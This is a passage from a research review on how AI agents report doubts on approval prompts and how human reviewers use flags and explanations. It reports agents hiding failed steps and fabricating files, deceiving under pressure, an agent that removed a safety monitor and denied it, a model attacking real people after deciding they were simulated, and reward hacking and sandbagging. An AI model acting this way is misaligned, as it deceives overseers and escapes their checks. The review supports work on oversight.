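If flags make a reviewer feel safe, that reviewer could approve more harmful actions than before, which wouldn't happen if the reviewer ignored every flag. The third premise in the case for showing suspicions is that reviewers don't become less careful in this way, whether or not a note appears. A note about "exports" might reassure the administrator by making the agent seem careful, and a prompt without a note might do so by implying that the agent found nothing wrong.

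### Warnings about compromised agents

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had 303 people work with agents that secretly acted against them. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip, in a session of about 40 minutes. One group saw a static disclaimer at the start. A second saw a persistent reminder, a small icon and warning beside each of the agent's responses. For a third, an alert interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious, and people had to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

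Afterwards, the researchers asked whether people had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing a risk. People noticed a risk 8.6% of the time with the static disclaimer, 20% with the persistent reminder and 25% with the interruptive alert. They correctly identified what was wrong only 2.7% of the time with the static disclaimer and 17.2% with the interruptive alert.

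Correct identification is a more convincing measure than noticing. Every task involved a compromised agent, so someone who answered "unsure" each time would have scored perfectly on noticing. Without honest agents for comparison, we can't tell from the noticing rates whether the alerts made people more discerning or just more suspicious.

The interruptive alert helped more on some tasks than on others. When the agent wrote a cover letter, noticing rose from 6.3% with the static disclaimer to 40% with the alert, but when it compared travel options, noticing rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking, since a person can reread a letter quickly but has to look up fares to check an itinerary. The samples are small, however. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the results are right,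 about 20 people did each task with the interruptive alert, so 15% would be three people and 40% would be eight.

People who missed the problem often trusted the system more afterwards, especially if they had seen the persistent or interruptive warnings. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These people seem to have taken the warnings as a sign of a well-designed system rather than as a reason to look for a problem.

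Participants' ratings of how pleasant the system was to use fit this explanation. People who noticed a problem gave about the same average rating with all three warnings (3.86, 3.87 and 3.96). Those who missed it gave an average of 4.12 with the static disclaimer, 4.30 with the reminder and 4.59 with the interruptive alert. The people who liked the system best were therefore those who missed the problem despite the interruptive alert, but Li and colleagues conclude that people value being interrupted.

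The experiment can't show that the warnings caused the rise in trust, because no group worked without warnings. Anyone who spends 40 minutes with an agent that seems to do good work may come to trust it more. People who missed the problems had also started out slightly more trusting.

Two other experiments found that warnings lowered trust. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Banners warning of this lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on whether people followed the chatbot's advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. After a debriefing, people who had used the interface rated their intention to rely on the chatbot's advice at 2.81, compared with 3.63 for a control group. The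 gap was already about a point before the debriefing, so the interface itself probably caused it.

Warnings can therefore raise or lower trust, perhaps depending on how specific they are. Someone who learns of a particular tactic has a reason to doubt a particular piece of advice, whereas a general alert may only show that somebody has thought about safety. If so, "Something wrote to this folder an hour ago" is less likely to give an administrator false reassurance than "Please review this action carefully".

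### A clearer screen and more confidence in missed errors

A screen can also reassure people by looking thorough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that does tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Participants could read the agent's records of its steps, but they found them long and repetitive.

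The second study compared three ways of summarizing finished work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between designs, which could account for some of the differences. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a step wrong.

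For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. They linked each item to its evidence and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used the ordinary screen for four answers and the new screen for the other four. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

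| | Ordinary screen | Screen with requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (of 48) | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

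Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% with the new screen, and both extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. Participants caught wrong answers faster but caught no more of them, much as in the vehicle experiments.

The change in participants' confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary screen, they were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their uncertainty could have prompted them to look again. With the new screen, they were about equally sure of both.

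Results from samples this small are heavily affected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations, which covers anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for confidence in missed errors starts at about zero. Studies of 12 people can show that a kind of mistake happens and suggest why, but they can't show how common it is or which screen is better. The participants were also judging finished answers, not deciding whether to allow an action.

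The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so the screen showed a tick even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. Participants did value learning what the agent had assumed and what it had failed to find. One participant in the second study preferred the list for this reason and felt the other two designs conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any". A note such as "I could not find the youth price, so I estimated it" would give people this information without a verdict on the whole answer.

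### Explanations help when they make checking easier

Explanations increased overreliance on AI systems even before agents were widely used. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), about 100 people per condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school entrance test questions. An AI system recommended an answer and showed its confidence. Adding an explanation did not improve overall accuracy. It tended to make people more accurate when the recommendation was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

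One version of the display also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer, but only when the system's confidence was relatively low, much like an agent that shows doubts only when it has them. In each set of 50 reviews, this happened for 7 of the 8 wrong recommendations and 18 of the 42 right ones. With this display, people agreed with the system less often when its confidence was low, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. One possible reason is that they still had to catch the system's high-confidence errors without seeing evidence for the opposite answer.

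*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI system's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds. These groups relied less on wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

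*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Across five studies, 731 participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's route highlighted. If the suggestion was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so people could catch the error by following the line.

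The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes but not in the easy or medium ones. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, so the results only partly support their theory. Other studies in the series fit the theory better. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to check than a highlighted line, because people had to trace them through the maze themselves. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more for a right answer.

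An explanation helps when it makes checking easier. The detailed displays in the vehicle task left people to find the error themselves, which may be why the displays did not help them reject more wrong advice. Checking may be harder in an approval prompt than in the maze experiments, where every wrong route visibly crossed a wall, because an agent can give a wrong explanation with no visible flaw.

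People also often accept wrong suggestions when the question is hard. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people questions on which a language model had low confidence, along with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. In the main analysis of 122 questions, people adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's own answer was right and 61% when it was wrong.

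Following the model did not make people less accurate on average. On the questions it got wrong, people were right 24.6% of the time with its suggestions and 19.3% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people would have got these questions wrong anyway. But the suggestions did some harm on individual questions. On 15 of the full set of 191, most people answered correctly without help, but most of those who saw two wrong suggestions did not.

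Xu and colleagues also attribute their results to the effort of checking. Suggestions helped when they pointed people to the relevant part of a long text, and did harm when people used them as a shortcut through tedious work. Some questions were about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In six of these, the assistant was deceptive and most people missed it on their own, but most got it right with the model's suggestions. Six cases are too few to show how often this would happen, but a good suspicion should have a similar effect, making people look again at something they would have dismissed.

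### What a missing flag tells the reviewer

Most approval prompts would have no flag, and reviewers will draw conclusions from that too. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often infer things from what is left unsaid in a conversation, and that they tend to read a language model's plain statements as confident ones. One of Buçinca and colleagues' designs showed a confidence figure only when the system was unsure, so a missing figure implied that the system was confident.

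If the agent is honest and good at spotting problems, this inference is correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, an agent that flags 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones catches 4 of the 5 harmful requests, which leaves 1 among about 946 requests without a flag. A request without a flag is therefore harmful about 0.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for all requests. In general:

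chance that a request without a flag is harmful = (1 − h)b / [(1 − h)b + (1 − f)(1 − b)]

As before, b is the share of requests that are harmful, and h and f are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the agent flags. The lower h is, the less reassuring a missing flag should be. If the agent flags harmful and harmless requests at the same rate (h = f), a missing flag gives the reviewer no information about whether a request is harmful.

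A compromised agent might never flag its own harmful actions, so h would be zero. If it flagged nothing at all, 0.5% of its unflagged requests would be harmful, the same rate as for all requests. If it still flagged 5% of harmless requests to look normal, the rate would be very slightly higher. Either way, the prompt would look just like one from an honest agent that had found nothing wrong.

Reviewers usually won't know whether an agent is compromised. The table assumes that some of the 5 harmful requests are honest mistakes, which the agent flags 80% of the time, and that the rest come from compromised agents, which never flag them. Both kinds of agent flag 5% of harmless requests.

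| Harmful requests from compromised agents | Harmful requests without a flag (average) | Chance that a request without a flag is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 1 | 0.11% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.6 | 0.27% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.53% |

In the middle row, compromised agents make 40% of all harmful requests but 77% of the unflagged ones. Honest agents flag many of their mistakes, so the unflagged harmful requests are mostly deliberate. A compromised agent might also make far more harmful requests than an honest one, in which case an unflagged request would be much riskier than the table shows.

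Suppose that without flags, a reviewer catches half of the 5 harmful requests and approves the other 2.5. With flags, the same reviewer stops every flagged harmful request but approves everything else without looking. The reviewer now approves 1 harmful request if all five come from honest mistakes (first row), 2.6 if two come from compromised agents (second row), and 5 if all five do (third row). So the flags still reduce harm in the first case, even though the reviewer never checks unflagged requests. They no longer help in the second case, and in the third they double the number of harmful requests approved.

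This example favors flags by assuming that the reviewer checks every one, even though only 7% are right. It also assumes that the reviewer ignores all prompts without flags, which counts against flags. The result depends on how much less carefully people check prompts without flags, which none of the experiments above measured.

The absence of a warning can also mislead reviewers, even when the agent is honest. Xu and colleagues found that the model's confidence helped predict whether it was right across their full set of questions, but was no better than chance on questions about deception. The model was judging other assistants' behaviour, not its own. Still, if an agent raised a flag only when its confidence dropped, a missing flag might be least informative in cases involving deception.

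### A standing line about checks

A reviewer who sees no note can't tell whether the agent looked for problems and found none or never looked. To address this, each prompt could always include a line such as "Nothing unusual found. Checked: size of folder, date last opened." The administrator could then see that the agent had not checked for recent writes to "exports" or looked for a backup. Similarly, two participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study worried that the overview was missing details when the screen listed few or no assumptions. An empty section where reviewers expect information may raise doubts that a missing note would not.

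One objection to the standing line is that it also reassures reviewers. "Nothing unusual found" is a verdict, much like a green tick, and a compromised agent can write it as easily as an honest one. People may also stop noticing a line that appears on every prompt. Only 24% of the people shown Li and colleagues' static disclaimer noticed it. The worst outcome would be a reviewer who no longer reads the list of checks but still feels safer because it is there.

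Leaving out the verdict would reduce this risk. The line could say "Checked: size of folder, date last opened. Not checked: recent writes, backups." This gives the administrator two things to look into without claiming that the deletion is safe. It also limits the reassurance to problems the checks could have found. A check for recent writes might reveal a program using the folder, but it would not reveal that the company has to keep the files for its auditors.

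The list of checks would be more credible if software outside the agent's control produced it from a record of the agent's actions. A compromised agent could not claim to have run a check it skipped. But the record would show only that the agent looked at the timestamps, not that it understood them or reported what it found.

Designers could also make reviewers do some of the checking themselves, for example by having the administrator open the folder's log before approving a permanent deletion. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce overreliance but annoy people, so it would suit rare, irreversible actions better than routine commands. The standing line might also work best if it appeared only on prompts for those rare actions, where a reviewer has more reason to read it.

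## Whether agents notice problems and report them truthfully

A note about the recent write to "exports" can reach the administrator only if the agent sees the write, recognizes that it matters and mentions it. The fourth premise in the case for showing suspicions is that agents do all three. But even an honest agent can't report the write if it never looked at the timestamps, and one that did look may still not mention it.

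### Calibrated confidence and useful confidence

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an agent proposes 100 deletions and marks 60 of them "90% sure" and the other 40 "60% sure". It is calibrated if 54 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 are correct. If only 42 and 16 are correct, the agent is overconfident by 20 percentage points at both levels.

The overconfident agent can still be useful, because the deletions it is more confident about are sound more often (70% against 40%), and a developer who knew its record could correct the figures. If the agent instead marked all 100 deletions "78% sure" and 78 were sound, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its figures would not help the administrator tell which 22 to refuse.

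Researchers use the word discrimination for an agent's ability to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher figure than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. If the figures form two equally wide bell curves, as in the earlier model of reviewers, AUROC converts to sensitivity:

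d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

### Agents' predictions of their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both calibration and discrimination on 100 difficult software tasks. Three models attempted the tasks, and a second copy of each model estimated the chance of success. The copy made one estimate before the attempt, from the task description and the existing code, and another after reading the finished change. In a further version, the researchers told the copy to search the finished change for bugs before estimating.

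| Model | Tasks solved | Success predicted afterwards | AUROC in advance | AUROC afterwards | AUROC after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and they were much more likely to be confident about a failed attempt than to doubt a successful one. For failed attempts, 62% of the estimates put the chance of success at 70% or more, while for successful attempts only 11% put it below 30%.

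The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. Even an AUROC of 0.64 corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.5, whereas the reviewer in the earlier example had a d′ of 1.28 without any help. With 100 tasks, each AUROC is uncertain by more than 0.1 in either direction, so chance could explain why estimates made in advance look slightly better. But one case suggests that reading a plausible-looking change can make an estimate too optimistic. A copy that had read only the existing code gave a 45% chance of success, pointing out that the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. Another copy gave 82% after reading the change, which failed.

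An approval prompt usually interrupts a job partway through, so the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected during the work are the most relevant. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. This growing doubt did not predict failure, since the estimates fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and 38 points on attempts that failed. A reviewer who heeded these doubts would become stricter (a change in c) without getting better at choosing what to refuse (d′).

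Telling the copy to look for bugs made its estimates less inflated. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount on failures (12 points) as on successes (11 points). Gemini's fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, which suggests that these two got somewhat better at telling failures from successes, though neither difference was statistically significant.

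In one task, a change added a field to a search request. The ordinary check estimated an 85% chance that the change would succeed. The bug search found that later code would drop the field from the results, and estimated a 25% chance. The change failed. A programmer can look at the later code, so showing this finding on an approval prompt would be more useful than showing either percentage.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar overconfidence with three methods of asking agents for a confidence figure. It suggests that an agent tends to justify an action once it has committed to it. Approval prompts appear at exactly this point. The figures were useful for ranking cases, but not as probabilities unless someone first corrected them against past results.

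Training can improve these predictions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model when its stated confidence matched the eventual outcome. The agent learned to recognize early which tasks it would fail, and its success rate did not fall. However, it learned which tasks were hard without learning to tell which attempts at a task were going wrong. An agent trained this way might learn that vague requests to clear storage often end badly, which an experienced administrator already knows, and still miss the sign that "exports" is in use.

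Software can also estimate confidence without asking the agent. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated it from the record of an agent's steps, and their method outperformed others on eight benchmarks. This avoids the problem of agents justifying themselves, but it gives the reviewer a number rather than a fact to check.

Agents also differ in whether they admit that they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured how often models guessed when they couldn't answer a factual question correctly, and the rates varied widely. This suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model. But a model could score 0% by declining every question, so a low rate doesn't show that it declines only the questions it would get wrong. The test also covered only factual questions, and an agent that admits it doesn't know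 a date may still assume that a folder is unused.

Hostile instructions are even harder to report. A prompt injection works when the agent mistakes it for part of its task, so an agent that obeys one often has no suspicion to report. Even an agent that recognizes an attack may ask the wrong account for confirmation, as in Kodathala and colleagues' email case.

### Four ways to misreport a doubt

Suppose that the agent has noticed the write to "exports" and suspects that a program is using the folder. Its report to the administrator could still be wrong in four ways:

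- It leaves the doubt out.
- It invents a doubt, for example by warning that the company may need the files for a lawsuit when nothing suggested this.
- It gives a real doubt but the wrong reason. It might write that the folder's name looks important, when in fact the recent write made it hesitate.
- It misstates the strength of the doubt, for example by writing "a very small chance" when it has treated the risk as serious in its planning.

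An agent that leaves out doubts lowers the share of harmful requests flagged (h in the earlier formula for the accuracy of flags), and one that invents doubts raises the share of harmless requests flagged (f). Giving the wrong reason for a doubt can also do harm, because the administrator may check the folder's name, find that it means nothing, and approve the deletion. Misstating how strong a doubt is matters most when the reviewer has only the agent's confidence to judge by.

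### Planted hints and the reasons models give

Faithfulness is how closely an agent's stated reasons and doubts match what actually guided it. Researchers often test it by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

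Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. One kind of hint presented the answer as the product of unauthorized access to a system, which a reviewer would want to know about. Claude mentioned this kind 41% of the time and R1 19%.

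In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for choosing those answers. The model learned to use the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six training environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Multiple-choice questions make this kind of omission easy, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. A complicated plan may force it to write out more of its reasoning, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this protection is getting weaker. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was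 about 6 minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote much less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching. Agents may therefore write less reasoning if reviewers start reading it for signs of doubt.

A planted-hint test would suit approval prompts well. Researchers could give an agent the same folder to clean up many times, with a recent write to the folder in half of the runs. If the agent proposed deletion less often when the write was there, it must have noticed the write. They could then take the runs where the agent asked for approval despite the write and count how often its note to the reviewer mentioned it.

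### Agents that hide failed steps

The clearest evidence that agents leave things out comes from tasks that researchers have made impossible. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models 200 ordinary office tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. Each task contained a problem that an honest agent would have reported to the user. The users' instructions never encouraged the agents to lie.

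| What was wrong | Average share of agents' reports that hid it | Average share of runs in which the agent made up a file |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 63% | – |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76% | – |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | 54% (the agent used the other file) | – |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72% | 22% |
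| The file did not exist | 61% | 45% |

Some agents had clearly noticed the problem. One agent logged "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose of a blood thinner. In the worst cases, an agent wrote a medical record or policy report itself, saved it under the name the user had asked for, and analysed it as if it were real. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if its answer or the file contained any hint that the content was made up, so these rates are conservative.

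They call the behaviour deception, but they define it as a final report that makes the work look more successful than the record of events shows, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. They suggest that it happens because developers train models to give answers that look complete and helpful, and because a tool failure reaches the agent as a brief line of text that it can easily treat as a minor glitch.

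Models hid fewer failures when they didn't have to answer in a fixed format. Guo and colleagues retested three of the models on the tasks with a broken tool or an unhelpful file, many of which required a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When they removed this requirement, the share of hidden failures fell from 88% to 48% for one model, from 95% to 73% for another and from 88% to 53% for the third. An approval prompt with a command, a short description and no place for doubts is also a fixed format, so adding a place for doubts may lead agents to report some they would otherwise omit.

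Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but they still hid failures 25–50% of the time, compared with 64–83% without those instructions. These figures describe reports after the work was done, so they may not apply to prompts before an action, and the models were from 2025 or earlier. Training seemed to make a difference. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained against deception, never hid that a file didn't exist, but it hid 63% of its failures to read one.

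*DECEPEVAL* (2026), a newer benchmark by Xu, Yu and colleagues, tested what makes agents more likely to deceive. Each of its 1,532 tasks had a neutral version and a version that added pressure (such as a threat of replacement), an incentive, an opportunity to go unnoticed, or a conflict between goals. Both versions gave the agent the relevant facts, so a false report was unlikely to come from ignorance. The study covered nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6-Sol.

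| Kind of task | Average deception rate, neutral version | Average deception rate, altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Coding | 10% | 37% |
| Long jobs with changing facts | 31% | 87% |

Some agents that looked honest in neutral conditions became deceptive in others. On long jobs, Grok 4.5's deception rate rose from 3% to nearly 100%, and GPT 5.6-Sol's rose from under 2% to 48%. In the tasks that involved tools, eight of the nine models deceived more under incentives than under the other conditions. An agent that stands to gain from finishing a job has the same kind of incentive to leave its doubts off an approval prompt.

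Some of the altered tasks came close to asking for deception. In one, a department wanted an assessment to keep its original conclusion despite new evidence, so an agent that complied was partly following orders. Another language model also judged which answers were deceptive, although it agreed with people on 97% of a sample of 100. Even so, the difference between the neutral and altered versions is large enough that a developer can't test an agent's honesty in neutral conditions and assume the result will hold under a deadline.

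Deception was least common in software engineering, where tests can expose a false claim. This supports asking agents to report what they discovered as well as their general doubts.

### The agent that removed a monitor and denied it

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its own agents weakened safety monitoring while doing routine engineering work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one happened on 3 October and that OpenAI discovered the other on 6 October. The agents had misread ordinary instructions as permission to do this.

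*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) gives a fuller account. In the first case, a researcher had told an agent not to post messages while it searched a chat archive. The agent initially decided that this rule didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, and a second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. It truthfully told the researcher that no messages had been sent, but didn't mention that it had suppressed the alerts.

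In the second case, another agent had explicitly told the agent never to disable the monitor. The agent passed the job on with a looser instruction, and both the monitor and the test that checked for it were removed. The agent reported that the work was done, and when the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

In both cases, the agent noticed the issue, because it considered whether the monitoring should stay. It settled the question by reinterpreting an instruction, without evidence that anyone else could check, and then said nothing about it. If the software had required the agent to list the questions it had settled itself, the researcher in the first case might have learned of the warning. This requirement would probably have been less help in the second case, where the agent gave a false answer even to a direct question.

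OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but has no "satisfying explanation" for it. The two cases show that an agent can misreport its work without an attacker or a test designed to tempt it, but not how often this happens. According to 凤凰网, the agents' written reasoning remained readable throughout, so someone could have found their doubts there, but the agents didn't mention them to their users.

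### When an agent suspects a test

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being tested, 凤凰网 reports. Gemini 4 Argon wrote outright that the evaluator was reading its reasoning. But a model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and might well do so when reasoning carefully about an artificial task.

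Anthropic used a stricter measure on the same model, based on signs of what was going on inside it. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company looked for transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found this in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

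This uncertainty affects most of the evidence on honesty, because researchers gather it in tests. A model that suspects it is being tested might admit more of its failures than it would in real use. It might also assume the task is fictional and see no harm in a false report.

The note "this may be a test" would be nearly useless to the administrator if the agent also wrote it on 96% of real prompts, because h and f would then be about equal. AISI's figure doesn't show how often the suspicion arises in ordinary work.

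A security incident at AISI shows how such a suspicion can do harm. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

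The model seems to have used its suspicion as a reason to go ahead. A reviewer who sees "these files look made up" should therefore treat the note as a warning about the agent rather than reassurance about the files. When questioned directly, the model also gave an answer that had not appeared in its own reasoning. Asking the agent "Who could this harm if it is real?" might work better than waiting for it to volunteer a doubt, though the denial at OpenAI shows that a direct question can fail too.

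### What training rewards

Agents may learn to keep quiet about their doubts because reviewers are less likely to approve an action when the agent reports doubts about it. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, a model repeatedly tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose the score is 1 for a job that looks finished, 0 if the reviewer refuses the action, and −4 if the developer discovers that the action did harm. Suppose also that the agent thinks deleting "exports" has a 20% chance of doing harm, and that the developer discovers half of all harm.

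If the reviewer approves, the agent has a 90% chance of scoring 1 and a 10% chance of scoring −4, or 0.5 on average. If reviewers approve 97% of prompts without a note and 60% of prompts with one, the agent's expected score is 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.485 when it keeps quiet and 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 when it mentions the doubt. Over many such cases, training would teach it to keep quiet, although no one intended this. The agent benefits from keeping quiet when harm often goes undiscovered or lowers its score only a little. If the developer discovered all harm and scored it at −6, approval would be worth −0.4 on average, and the agent would do better to mention the doubt or drop the plan.

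Rewarding the agent for each doubt it reports creates the opposite problem. When the agent is certain that an action is sound, approval is worth 1, so it earns 0.97 by staying silent. With a bonus of 0.4 for every note, it earns 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 by reporting a needless doubt, so it will report one every time. A bonus of 0.3 works in this example because a note earns more than silence in the doubtful case (0.60 against 0.485) but less in the certain one (0.90 against 0.97). It stops working once tired reviewers begin to ignore notes. If they approve 97% of prompts with or without a note, even a tiny bonus leads the agent to report a doubt about every action, which would tire reviewers further.

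A developer could instead reward accuracy. One standard rule subtracts (s − y)² from the score, where s is the chance of harm that the agent states and y is 1 if harm follows and 0 if it does not. If the agent's real estimate is q, the expected penalty is:

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s²

The average penalty is smallest when the probability the agent states, s, equals its real estimate, q, so exaggerating and understating both increase the penalty. If the real estimate is 20%, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 20%, 0.20 for stating 0% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

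But the agent gains only 0.04 by being honest rather than claiming that there is no risk, and it loses 0.185 in refused approvals by mentioning the doubt. The developer would have to give accuracy nearly five times as much weight for the gain to match the loss. Also, when the reviewer refuses an action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm, so the developer has no value for y in many of the cases that matter most.

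### Rewarding honesty separately

A different solution is to make sure that an honest report can't affect the score for the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with this approach. After answering a user, a version of GPT-5 Thinking was instructed to write a "confession" that listed everything the answer should have done, assessed whether the answer had done each thing, and noted any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate scoring model rewarded the confession only for honesty and completeness. A model that cheated on a task and admitted it kept its score for the task and also earned the reward for the confession.

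OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, not just the bad ones. If the model broke instructions in half of its answers, it failed to confess in about 9% of those answers. If it broke them in a fifth, the figure is 22%. Most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as not realizing it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore addresses whether a model reports problems much more than whether it notices them.

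OpenAI tested whether a model that learned to cheat on a task would also learn to cheat on its confessions. The task was to write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the scoring model was a weak one that was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to get credit by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. Its score rose while its real accuracy fell. The same weak model scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end the trained model admitted nearly every failure.

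*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) offers an explanation for why a model that learns to cheat could still learn to confess. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer, it will learn to fool the scorer. In the confession, claiming innocence might also work 50% of the time, but the model can usually prove its guilt by showing how it cheated, so honesty is easier and better rewarded. This holds only if the scorer can confirm honest confessions more often than it believes false ones. A doubt about what a user wanted would be harder to confirm than a trick in some code.

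Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions changed little, so the training did not seem to make it invent many faults. When it had behaved badly, it became more likely to admit failure instead of claiming to be unsure, as it often had before. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the confessions seemed to get worse. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid triggering a rule against its release.

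Another weakness of confessions, which Barak and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model may answer the set questions honestly and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A model's ordinary reasoning isn't limited to set questions and can reveal surprises, so they see confessions and reasoning as complementary. In several of their tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, though those tests mostly concerned the influence of hints and biases, not misconduct.

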